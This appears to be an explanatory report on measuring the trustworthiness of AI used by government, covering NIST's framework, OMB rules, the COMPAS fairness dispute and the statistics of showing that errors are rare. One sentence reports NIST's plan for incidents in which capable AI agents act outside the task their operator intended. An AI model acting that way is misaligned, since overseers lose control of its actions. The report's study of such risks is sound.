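# Measuring the trustworthiness of AI systems used by government

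## What trustworthiness, risk and a verifiable metric mean when government uses AI

Public bodies use AI systems to flag benefit claims for possible fraud, match faces against photographs, summarise asylum interviews and support military decisions. Measuring the trustworthiness of such a system means gathering evidence on whether an agency would be justified in relying on it for a particular job. The people who do this work draw on statistics, software testing, security research, auditing and administrative law, and have not settled on common methods.

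A benefits office might consider using a model that gives every new claim a fraud score and sends the highest-scoring claims to investigators. The office would want to know how many fraudulent claims the model catches, how many honest claimants it flags by mistake, and whether those mistakes fall more heavily on some groups than on others. It would also want to know what happens to a claimant's money during an investigation, and whether the model sorts claims any better than the caseworkers who do it now. Other questions are whether a fraudster who learned how the scoring works could evade it, whether the office could explain a flag to the claimant or a judge, and whether the answers will still hold in a year, when the benefit rules and the claimants have changed. A vendor will answer most of these questions in a sales meeting, but the office still has to work out whether it can check those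 answers.

Even the plainest of these questions can mislead. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent and that the model catches 800 of them. Suppose also that its false positive rate, the share of people who should not be flagged whom the system flags, is 2 per cent. Two per cent of the 99,000 honest claimants comes to 1,980 people. Investigators then receive 2,780 files, and about seven in ten concern someone who did nothing wrong. The vendor could still truthfully call the model 98 per cent accurate. (A model that flagged nobody at all would be 99 per cent accurate.)

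### Risk, trustworthiness and trust

Much of the official vocabulary comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST defines risk as a composite of how likely an event is and how large its consequences would be, but doesn't prescribe a formula for combining the two. The usual method is to multiply them, which makes a 1-in-100 chance of losing $100 equal to a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $10,000. A benefits office might reasonably reject that equivalence, because the larger loss could mean an eviction. NIST leaves each organisation to decide, within legal limits, how much risk is acceptable, and calls this level its risk tolerance.

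Trustworthiness covers the properties that would justify relying on a system for a given use. NIST names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

- It is valid and reliable. NIST treats this as the base for the rest, since there is little point in securing or explaining a fraud model that cannot pick out fraud.
- It is safe, meaning that under defined conditions it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
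- It is secure and resilient, so that it keeps out unauthorised users and can return to normal after an attack or another unexpected event.
- It is accountable and transparent. People who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, and somebody answers for the results.
- It is explainable and interpretable. Explainability concerns the mechanism inside the system; interpretability concerns what an output means in use, for instance what a score of 0.8 entitles an investigator to conclude.
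- It is privacy-enhanced.
- It is fair, with harmful bias managed.

A good score on one characteristic does not make up for a bad score on another. NIST calls trustworthiness "only as strong as its weakest characteristics" and gives the example of an accurate but opaque system, which it considers undesirable.

Trust differs from trustworthiness because it is an attitude people hold. Caseworkers can trust a bad model and distrust a good one. NIST warns that people may assume AI systems work well in all settings and often see them as more objective than humans, whether or not they are. If the benefits office surveys its caseworkers and nine in ten like the new tool, the office has learned what they think of it but almost nothing about the claimants the tool wrongly flags.

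### What makes a metric worth having

A metric is a rule that turns observations of a system into a number. For example, the false positive rate is the number of honest claimants the model flagged divided by the total number of honest claimants. Calculating it requires a ground truth, the correct answer against which the office scores the model's output. For fraud, the closest thing to ground truth is the outcome of an investigation. If the office investigates only the claims that the model flags, it never finds out how much fraud the model missed.

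Validity is the degree to which a metric measures what it is said to measure. Suppose the office counts a flag as correct whenever the claim ends in a stopped payment. Some payments stop because the claimant missed the deadline for answering a letter, so what the office reports as fraud detection would in part be a measure of how well people cope with official post. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, describes the same error in tests of AI models, where developers claim "mathematical reasoning" based on a score for answering maths problems. The paper was written for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced AI models. A valid metric differs from a validated system. The international standard that NIST quotes defines validation as confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements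 of its intended use, and nobody can do that with a metric that measures something else.

Repeatability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. For example, an evaluator might run 500 settled claims through the model on Monday and again on Tuesday. The measurement is repeatable if the false positive rates are 2.1 and 2.0 per cent, but not if they are 2 and 9 per cent because a second colleague judged the claims differently.

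System reliability is the degree to which a system performs its task consistently. It is a property of the system, not of the measurement, so a test can give repeatable results about an unreliable system. For example, if a chatbot gives claimants different answers to the same question about a third of the time, a careful test could find that same rate on every run.

A claim or metric is verifiable when someone can check it without having to trust the party making the claim. "Ninety-eight per cent accurate" in a brochure is not verifiable on its own. The office can verify the figure for itself by running the model on 5,000 settled cases that the vendor has never seen and counting the errors. A claimant's lawyer who cannot see those cases must still take the office's word for the result, so whether a metric is verifiable depends on who is checking it.

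### Why government is a special case

A shopper who dislikes a retailer's chatbot can buy somewhere else, and the retailer will notice falling sales. A benefits claimant has only one office to deal with, so people who are wrongly flagged stay in the system. The office therefore has to look for its errors, because it can't detect them through lost customers as a business could.

A government office's decisions also carry legal force. A wrong flag can lead to a stopped payment or a penalty that stands until somebody overturns it, so the person affected needs a way to appeal. A false positive rate of 2 per cent may help a minister decide whether to buy the model, but a tribunal hearing an appeal has to decide whether one particular claimant was wrongly flagged. The office therefore needs a record of how it reached each decision as well as evidence about the system as a whole.

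Agencies often buy AI systems from vendors, which may not share the code, model or training data. The White House Office of Management and Budget's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) lets an agency without such access query the service and observe the outputs, or give test data to the vendor and get the results back. The memorandum treats these as alternatives, but querying the service provides much stronger evidence because the agency sees the answers for itself. If it hands over its test cases, it has to trust the vendor to run them honestly and not tune the product to them.

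### Where the law marks out high-stakes use

A use of AI is high-stakes if an error can deprive a person of liberty, income, legal status, safety or life. Lawmakers and officials have their own definitions, which cover roughly the same uses and determine which systems face the strictest rules.

In M-25-21 the term is "high-impact" AI. OMB applies it where an AI output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of six interests:

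- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including classified information.

OMB also lists fifteen categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include risk assessments in asylum and immigration cases, the identification of criminal suspects, decisions on continued eligibility for benefits, and the detection of fraudulent use of government services, which covers the fraud-flagging model. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing. If the use remains high-impact, the agency must follow minimum practices, including testing, an impact assessment and a route of appeal. The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems, so it excludes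 much military use, however high the stakes.

In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026), director of the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, interprets the term "principal basis" for recruitment. He writes that an AI output is generally not a principal basis when an official independently reviews the underlying record and reaches a conclusion that the record justifies. It is a principal basis when officials in practice ratify the output, regardless of the written procedure. Kupor presents this as his agency's view and not as an official OMB determination. If the same reasoning holds for benefits, the legal status of the fraud model depends on whether investigators review each file independently or simply approve the model's output. The office would have to measure that too, for example by checking how often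 investigators overrule the model and whether they do so when it is wrong.

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists stand-alone high-risk uses, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The duties attached to these uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported. The deadline for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The European Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still in draft when the firm wrote its summary.

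COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, another law firm's account, attributes the delay to the harmonised standards and conformity assessment arrangements, which were still being developed. The EU had therefore created a legal category for high-risk systems before it had an agreed way to test whether a system complies.

### The measurement problem NIST described

NIST had already identified that gap in January 2023, when it listed the "lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods for risk and trustworthiness" among the challenges of managing AI risk. It added that methods may not carry over from one use to another. For example, a metric for face matching can rely on a fairly clear ground truth, since two photographs either show the same person or do not. That metric will be of little use for judging a summary of an asylum interview, which has no single correct version.

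NIST observes that institutions develop metrics, and that these may reflect factors unrelated to the harm in question. For example, an office that already tracks money recovered will be tempted to judge its fraud model by that amount. Metrics can also be too simple, be open to gaming, or hide differences between groups. NIST points out that the people a system harms are not always its users. When a caseworker uses a model, for example, the benefit claimant bears the consequences of its errors.

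The way agencies acquire AI also makes its risks harder to measure. A developer and the agency that deploys its product may measure risk by different methods, and the developer may not disclose its method. The developer also tests a general-purpose model early, before anyone has connected it to benefit records, and some risks appear only later. NIST notes that the deploying organisation may not realise that its use carries risks the developer never considered.

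A system may also perform differently in operation than in the laboratory. The fraud model may do well on clean historical files but badly on claims with missing pages, handled by a rushed caseworker. Some risks only emerge once a system is running, and NIST asks organisations to track these and look for ways to measure them. This has become more urgent with AI agents, which take actions through software tools as well as producing text. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's plan for voluntary principles on incidents in which highly capable agents act outside the task their operator intended.

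Inscrutability is another obstacle. NIST attributes it to systems whose workings are hard to explain, uncertainty inherent in the systems, and thin documentation, and better documentation would help with only the last of these.

The last item on NIST's list is the human baseline. To say that the fraud model is good enough, the office needs to know how often caseworkers wrongly suspect honest people, and it may never have counted. Even with that count, the comparison is difficult because people and AI systems do the job differently. A flawed model makes the same mistake about everyone who fits the pattern, whereas a tired caseworker's mistakes are scattered.

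According to NIST, being unable to measure a risk properly does not imply that the risk is high or that it is low. It is therefore a mistake for a vendor to present an absence of recorded harm as proof of safety, or for a critic to treat an untested system as a harmful one. A benefits office that cannot measure its model's errors does not know how many there are, and it has to decide whether it is willing to act without knowing.

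NIST researchers have since described a similar difficulty. In a post that cites the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025, Keller and colleagues write that many evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, "much less whether the measurements are valid". They report that many evaluations lack a human or other non-AI baseline and that evaluators often neglect systems already in use. They consider it an open question how well tests before deployment predict performance afterwards. NIST now keeps a public catalogue of AI metrics, but this does not amount to agreement on which ones to use. Work on AI agents is at an even earlier stage. In slides for an April 2026 webinar, NIST (2026) called measuring agents a "shared challenge" and asked the audience what practical problems they were running into.

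NIST is revising the framework, according to a notice in an online edition of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The notice explains that the Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These changes do not obviously affect the passage on measurement, though removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion could affect how NIST words the characteristic of fairness. In February 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026), the American Bankers Association and eight other trade bodies urged the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, to keep the framework's core structure while it prepared "targeted modifications". NIST's notice gives no date for the new version. In the meantime, the agency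 has continued to build on version 1.0. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a companion profile on critical infrastructure, which it announced on its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page.

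## Why a single number for trustworthiness is hard to define

Nobody can observe fairness, safety or trustworthiness directly, whereas a nurse can get close to a patient's true height by averaging several tape-measure readings. Social scientists call such unobservable ideas constructs and measure them through observable things that seem to go with them, such as income as a stand-in for social class. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that many of the harms people attribute to unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and its stand-in.

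More data will not fix such a mismatch. Averaging works for the tape measure because its errors are as likely to be too high as too low. Jacobs and Wallach contrast this with dating websites, where people overstate their height, men more than women. Averaging a million profiles would give a very precise but incorrect height.

### From an idea to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a scheme from political science, where researchers have spent decades measuring contested ideas such as democracy. They apply it to generative AI, though it also suits other systems. It separates four things that developers tend to run together. Suppose a court wants to know how many defendants reoffend, so that it can check a risk score against what happened:

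- The broad concept is everything people might mean by reoffending, from murder to an unpaid fare.
- The precise definition settles what counts. The court might choose "commits a new crime within two years".
- The instrument is the procedure that produces the number, such as a search of police records for new arrests.
- The score is the result, for instance that 45 per cent of defendants reoffended.

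A court's definition of a concept can leave out what the court cares about. A judge who worries about violence learns little from a definition that treats shoplifting and stabbing alike. Statisticians have no special authority to settle what should count, so Wallach and colleagues want people to debate the definition before anyone builds a measurement tool. Their example is text that demeans social groups. Evaluators might define it as a list of patterns, such as comparing a group to animals, and add up how often each pattern occurs. Disabled people might then point out that the list omits calling them "inspirational", an omission they would struggle to spot in the code of a finished classifier.

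The court defines reoffending as committing another crime but measures it by arrests. This measure misses every crime that never led to an arrest, and it counts people whom the police arrested by mistake. According to FBI figures cited in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), police cleared (broadly, solved) 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, its residents will have more arrests for the same amount of crime, and the court will record them as reoffending more.

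The same substitution appears in the literature on COMPAS, a commercial score that rates US defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Its maker, Northpointe, describes the predicted outcome as a new "offense" in its practitioners' guide, according to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which explains the method of an investigation by the US newsroom ProPublica. Jacobs and Wallach quote the COMPAS documentation as saying "arrest", and ProPublica tested the score against arrests.

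Running the instrument on real data also introduces errors. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found mistakes in 3.75 per cent of a random sample of 400 cases. Jacobs and Wallach describe another such error, which Human Rights Watch reported in the UK's Universal Credit benefits system. The system counted the wages that reached a claimant's account in a rolling one-month window. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and would then receive too little benefit. The developers could have caught this with a repeatability check, moving the start of the window to see whether the claimant's calculated income changed.

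Checking validity takes more work, because there is no true value to compare the score with. Both papers describe seven kinds of evidence, and an agency can put most of them as ordinary questions:

- Do the scores look plausible to people who know the subject? (Face validity.)
- Does the measure cover everything that belongs to the concept and nothing else? (Content validity.)
- Does it agree with other, already validated measures of the same thing? (Convergent validity.)
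- Does it differ from measures of other things? (Discriminant validity.)
- Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? (Predictive validity.)
- Does it bear out what researchers already know about the concept? (Hypothesis validity.)
- What happens to people when somebody acts on the scores? (Consequential validity.)

Some of these checks can falsely reassure an agency. COMPAS would probably agree well with other risk scores that rely on arrests, because they share its flaw. Other checks can reveal a flaw, as one did in US healthcare, where models chose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs. Black patients had often had less access to care, so they had cost less than white patients with the same needs. Only 18 per cent of the patients one model selected were Black. Jacobs and Wallach relate that researchers found the fault by comparing the model's output with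 race and with patients' actual health. A test of how well the model predicted costs would have missed it.

Wallach and colleagues add that a measure whose validity is good enough for one purpose and population needs fresh checks for another, and that high-stakes uses need stronger evidence. Such checks remain uncommon. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes AI evaluators' attention to validity as limited, and benchmarks for language models have the same weakness.

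### COMPAS and the two meanings of fair

For its 2016 investigation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people booked into jail in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. It treated a medium or high score (5 or more) as a flag and looked for new arrests over the next two years. Its counts give these results:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
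| Had a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| Flags that proved correct | 63% | 59% |
| Flagged, among people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among people with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded that the score was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be flagged. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected that conclusion, arguing that in the same data a flag was about equally likely to be correct for both groups, a property known as predictive parity. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also defended COMPAS in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They tested calibration, which requires each score from 1 to 10 to correspond to the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups.

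Northpointe also objected that ProPublica should not have counted medium scores as flags. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied that the disparity grew when it counted only high scores, with Black defendants three times as likely to receive a false flag. Chouldechova found unequal error rates across the whole range of cut-offs, and explained them with a formula:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$$

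Here *p* is the base rate, the share of a group who are arrested again. *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who are arrested again. *FNR*, the false negative rate, is the share of people arrested again whom the system did not flag. *FPR*, the false positive rate, is the share of people not arrested again whom it flagged.

The formula comes from counting correct and wrong flags. Correct flags make up *p* × (1 − *FNR*) of the whole group. There are (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* wrong flags for every correct one, so multiplying this ratio by the share of correct flags gives the share of the group wrongly flagged. Dividing that by 1 − *p*, the share with no new arrest, gives the false positive rate.

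Two hypothetical groups of 1,000 people each have base rates of new arrest of 50 and 20 per cent. In both groups, 60 per cent of flags are correct and the system misses 40 per cent of true cases. In the first group, 500 people are arrested again and the system flags 300 of them. Since those 300 make up 60 per cent of all flags, the system must also wrongly flag 200 of the 500 people with no new arrest, a false positive rate of 40 per cent. In the second group, the system correctly flags 120 of the 200 people who are arrested again and wrongly flags 80 of the other 800, a false positive rate of 10 per cent. Although the court treats flags the same way in both groups, a person with no new arrest is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

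If the court makes the two groups' false positive rates equal, the groups will differ on another measure. It could lower the first group's rate to 10 per cent by allowing only 50 wrong flags. If 60 per cent of flags must still be correct, the system could then make only 75 correct flags in that group and would miss 85 per cent of true cases. Alternatively, the court could let the second group's rate rise to 40 per cent. That group would then have 320 wrong flags and 120 correct ones, so only 27 per cent of its flags would be correct.

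Chouldechova did a similar calculation for Broward County. To equalise false positive rates across groups while keeping flags equally accurate, COMPAS would have to miss about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who were later arrested again, up from 28 per cent. In some cases she would rather let the accuracy of flags differ slightly between groups, which allows a much wider range of error rates. One way to do this is to set a different cut-off for each group, but a court would first have to decide whether it may treat defendants differently by race.

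Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions. The first is that scores are calibrated in each group, so that about 30 per cent of the people with a score of 30 per cent have the outcome. The second is that both groups have the same average score among people who have the outcome, and the third is that they have the same average score among people who don't. A score can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and it can come close only if one of these is nearly true. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so replacing COMPAS with a judge's own estimates would not remove the trade-off.

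### What the formula leaves open

ProPublica denied ignoring base rates. It pointed to likelihood ratios, which compare how often a system flags people with and without the outcome. The ratios were 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. But when two groups have different base rates and equally accurate flags, their likelihood ratios must differ, so the gap is the same conflict in another form. ProPublica also took the ratios to mean that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Its own table shows the opposite, with 59 per cent of higher-scoring white defendants reoffending and 63 per cent of higher-scoring Black defendants.

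ProPublica had a stronger point in its regression analysis, which found that Black defendants were more likely to receive a higher score even after it adjusted for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending. In a similar check on people with no new arrest, Chouldechova found that Black defendants' odds of being flagged were 2.6 times those of white defendants, and 1.72 times after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. Those factors explain only part of the gap.

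The formula is arithmetic, but applying it to Broward County requires assuming that new arrests are an adequate record of reoffending. Chouldechova acknowledges that such comparisons may mislead if police catch offenders from one group more often than from another. The difference between 51 and 39 per cent, which causes the conflict, would then partly reflect policing.

More accurate flags would lower the false positive rates in both groups, so the formula is no reason to accept a poor system. If 90 per cent of flags were correct in the two invented groups instead of 60, the false positive rates would fall from 40 and 10 per cent to about 7 and 2. One group's rate would still be four times the other's, but far fewer innocent people in either group would be flagged. If every flag were correct, both rates would be zero and the conflict would disappear.

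A court that can't satisfy every definition can still have good reasons to prioritise one. When a flag leads to punishment, there is a strong case for focusing on false positives. Chouldechova models a rule that gives flagged defendants the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. Among people who don't reoffend, the average difference in sentence between two groups is the gap between maximum and minimum multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the gap were 12 months, the Broward rates would give Black defendants who don't reoffend about two and a half extra months on average. When a flag leads to help, such as a place on a treatment programme, missing someone who needs it may be the worse error.

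There is also a practical argument for calibration. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a score of 7 meant a greater risk in one group than in another, a judge who knew this would have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently. Another definition of fairness, statistical parity, requires the system to flag the same share of each group. Chouldechova thinks it suits hiring and admissions but is hard to justify for predicting crime.

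Jacobs and Wallach see the COMPAS dispute as a disagreement about values that both sides argued in mathematical terms, which hid the choice from the people it affected most. That seems right, and a benefits office buying a fraud model faces the same choice. If a flag stops a claimant's payments, the office has reason to prioritize a low false positive rate and write that into the contract. If it only asks for "a fair model", the vendor can pick whichever definition of fairness its product satisfies.

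### How weights decide the winner

Trustworthiness covers much more than fairness, so anyone who wants a single figure has to combine several scores. Suppose system A scores 0.95 for accuracy and 0.60 for fairness, while system B scores 0.80 for both. A weighted average produces these totals:

| Weight on accuracy / fairness | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 0.775 | 0.800 |
| 70 / 30 | 0.845 | 0.800 |

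System B scores higher with the first set of weights and system A with the second, although neither system has changed. The ranking changes when accuracy carries about 57 per cent of the weight. The office cannot determine by testing either system whether accuracy should carry 50 or 70 per cent. A vendor that knows the scores in advance can work out which weights favour its own system and recommend those.

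An average also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, which NIST's framework rejects. The office could instead judge each system by its lowest score, and B would then win regardless of the weights. But that rule makes sense only if 0.60 for fairness is worse than 0.80 for accuracy, and the two scores may not be comparable even though both run from 0 to 1.

The way an evaluator builds the fairness scale can matter as much as the weights. If a system has false positive rates of 40 per cent for one group and 10 per cent for another, an evaluator who subtracts the difference from 1 gets a fairness score of 0.70, while one who divides the smaller rate by the larger gets 0.25. With rates of 4 and 1 per cent, the first method gives 0.97 and the second still gives 0.25. Both methods are defensible, and a buyer who sees only the combined score cannot tell which one the evaluator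 used.

### The case for quantitative risk assessment

In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022), IBM researchers Piorkowski, Hind and Richards propose testing a finished AI model the way an inspector tests a house, as it stands and without knowing much about its construction. Their tests need only the model and its data, and cover five kinds of risk: inaccurate or uncertain predictions, unfairness, leaks of personal information, manipulation by attackers, and decisions that nobody can explain.

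Piorkowski and colleagues mainly argue that people can standardise and compare numbers. When they wrote, most rules and proposals on AI told organisations to follow and document a process, without setting a value for the system to reach. New York City requires independent auditors to check AI hiring tools for disparate impact, meaning worse outcomes for some groups, but doesn't set a pass mark. By contrast, US law sets a maximum for the electricity a refrigerator may use in a year. Piorkowski and colleagues want tests to work alongside qualitative review, much as a doctor asks how a patient feels and also orders a blood test.

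A useful metric should give the same result whoever runs it, measure the right construct and work across different types of model. A difference between two values should correspond to a real difference in risk, and the value should improve when the model does. A summary score should also be understandable to its readers, show how each part contributed, and give more weight to whatever matters most in the particular use. But weighting scores differently for each use makes them harder to compare. If a benefits office gives fairness half the weight and a tax office gives it 30 per cent, a score of 0.80 means something different in each.

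Choosing which measures to combine is also difficult. Piorkowski and colleagues count more than 70 fairness metrics and say the average practitioner needs help selecting and interpreting them. They also say the field still needs ways to assess how explainable a model is, especially to the people who receive the explanations.

Another objection is that tests of a model and its data leave out the office that uses it. The harm from a wrong fraud flag depends on how long the claimant's payments stop and whether the letter explains how to appeal. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and concluded that research often favours technical precision over social and ethical questions. They describe trustworthiness as a contested concept "shaped by those with the power to define it". They also note that some scholars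 use the word for a property of the system and others for people's perception of the system, so two "trustworthiness scores" might measure different things.

Scores can also change the behaviour of the people they measure. Jacobs and Wallach report that when US school districts began judging teachers by models of their pupils' test results, schools manipulated the scores and teachers taught to the test. One experienced teacher scored 6 out of 100 in one year and 96 the next, yet some districts used such scores to decide who kept their job. Jacobs and Wallach also fear that agencies will adopt a system labelled "fair" and stop questioning it.

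These objections apply strongly to a single score but much less to measuring each risk separately. A benefits office can reject a model because its false positive rate is too high without deciding how much extra privacy would make up for it. Wallach and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish each measurement with its definition, the instrument used and an account of how they checked its validity. The office could then dispute how a risk was measured, although Wallach and colleagues don't claim that better measurement alone will lead to better decisions.

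### NIST's catalogue of metrics

NIST's online Metrology Center lists many metrics and measurement methods separately, and links each to one or more characteristics in the AI Risk Management Framework. Entries give a short definition, the stages of a system's life at which the measure applies, the type of test, and references to the research behind it. Some also list software tools. The measures range from standard statistics to benchmarks and methods for simulating attacks.

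Anyone with a free account on the software-sharing site GitHub can propose an entry. Each submission is a structured text file describing one metric or method, and an online guide helps people without coding skills complete it in about half an hour. Review takes place in public, and NIST then considers accepted submissions for publication. NIST says the process is new and expects to refine it.

NIST states that inclusion in its catalogue does not amount to "endorsement, validation, or determination of suitability", and agencies should take that literally. For example, the catalogue includes CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark for stereotyping in language models. Wallach and colleagues criticise its developers for building it from a loose definition of a stereotype without first making that definition more precise. Crowdworkers had to decide for themselves, for instance, whether a factually true generalisation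 counts as a stereotype.

Measures of the same property can capture very different things. For explainability, NIST lists both the number of rules in a model's decision set and the difference in people's accuracy at a task with and without the system's explanations. A vendor can count rules in seconds, but a model with six rules may still confuse a caseworker. The second measure requires a trial with people, but it comes much closer to what a benefits office needs to know before relying on the explanations.

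## How much testing it takes to show that serious errors are rare

After choosing its metrics, a benefits office still has to decide how many cases to test. Suppose the error it most wants to avoid is a wrong flag that stops an honest claimant's payments, and it tests the fraud model on 500 honest claims without seeing one. A model that makes this error once in every 1,000 honest claims would still make none in a test of that size about 61 per cent of the time.

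### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance of an error on any one claim and *n* the number of claims tested. The chance of a clean result on one claim is 1 − *p*, so the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The office wants to rule out any error rate so high that a clean run would have been very unlikely. By convention "very unlikely" means 5 per cent, which gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

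Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system passes *n* tests without a failure, a government office can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For 500 tests the limit is 0.6 per cent, or 6,000 errors in a million decisions. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the office needs about 30,000 tests without a failure, and a rate just under that limit would still mean almost 100 errors in a million decisions.

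The 5 per cent is the risk that a bad system passes by luck. If 20 vendors each submitted a model that failed on average once in 10,000 claims, about one of the models would get through 30,000 tests without a failure.

If one failure occurs, the office has to set the combined chance of zero or one failures to 5 per cent. The limit then rises from 3/*n* to about 4.74/*n*, so showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,400 tests rather than 30,000. The office should choose between the two plans before it starts, because if it stops at 30,000 after a clean run but continues to 47,400 after a single failure, the risk of passing a bad system rises from 5 to nearly 8 per cent.

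The same arithmetic applies to safety tests of language models. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a model that refuses every one could still have a harm rate of nearly 0.6 per cent on requests of that kind. Kaur (2026), of the research lab at the security firm APIsec, argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that such benchmarks still have some value. A clean run of 299 prompts is enough to rule out a harm rate of 1 per cent. Clean results are much less informative about very rare harms. Kaur compares two models, one of which fails half as often as the other. If the worse model fails less than about 1.4 times in 100,000, even 100,000 clean results will not double the odds that the office has the better one.

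### When 30,000 tests are worth far fewer

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, but often they aren't. An evaluator who needs 30,000 claims might take 1,500 real ones and write 20 variants of each, changing the name, the wording or the order of the documents. If the model handles one variant correctly, it will probably handle the other 19 correctly too, so they add little information.

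Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of variants per case and *r* is the correlation between their results. The correlation is 0 if the variants fail independently and 1 if all 20 always pass or fail together. If *r* is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The 30,000 tests then give as much information as about 2,860 independent tests (30,000 / 10.5), which can only show that the error rate is below about 1 in 950.

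When a test finds no failures, *r* is hard to estimate because there is nothing to show whether failures cluster. A cautious analysis counts only the 1,500 original claims, which gives an upper limit of 0.2 per cent. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a proposed protocol for evaluating AI, shows how much the limit depends on the unit counted. It reports no false positives in 20 independent components, which puts the upper limit at 13.9 per cent. Dividing the same material into 54 finer units lowers the limit to 5.4 per cent, but the paper bases its safety claim on the 20 components.

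Test cases must also resemble the cases the system will handle in use. Suppose one real claim in 20 has missing pages and the model makes a serious error on one in 50 of those. These claims alone produce an overall error rate of 1 in 1,000. If the office tests only complete files, it could see 30,000 clean results and conclude that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that people speak loosely of a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment. They knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

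The rule of three also doesn't cover an adversary who chooses the inputs. A fraudster who finds the one kind of claim in 10,000 that gets past the model can submit that kind every time, and the model will fail every time. Even a fraudster who guesses at random will probably succeed with enough attempts. If each attempt has a 1-in-10,000 chance of success, 30,000 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, by the same formula the office used to decide how many tests to run. Random testing can't produce a failure rate that holds for every opponent. Kaur similarly points out that harm rates depend on how the evaluator prompts the model and scores its answers, as well as on the model itself.

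### How low the error rate has to be

The error rate an office should aim for depends on how common fraud is, because wrong flags can easily outnumber correct ones when most claimants are honest. If 1 per cent of 100,000 claimants are fraudulent and a tool judges 90 per cent of each group correctly, it flags 10,800 people, only 900 of them fraudulent. If a vendor demonstrated the same tool on 1,000 fraudulent and 1,000 honest claims, nine in ten flags would be correct.

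If the office wants at least half the flags to be correct, it can accept no more than 900 wrong ones, a false positive rate of about 0.9 per cent. It can show that the system meets this standard by testing it on about 330 honest claims and finding no wrong flags. If only one claimant in 10,000 were fraudulent, the office would need about 33,000 honest claims to show that the system met the same standard.

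Testing for missed fraud is harder, because a random sample of 1,000 claims contains only about ten fraudulent ones. A tool that catches all ten could still be missing 26 per cent of fraud. To show that it misses less than 1 per cent, the tool would have to catch every one of about 300 fraudulent claims. The office would have to investigate about 30,000 random claims to find that many.

### Aircraft and driverless cars

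Engineers met the same problem decades ago with software for aircraft, where a common requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini asked how much failure-free running would justify believing such a figure. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with some degree of belief and updates it as evidence comes in. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the program, the chance that it survives a further time *t* after a clean test of length *t*₀ is

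$$\frac{t_0}{t+t_0}$$

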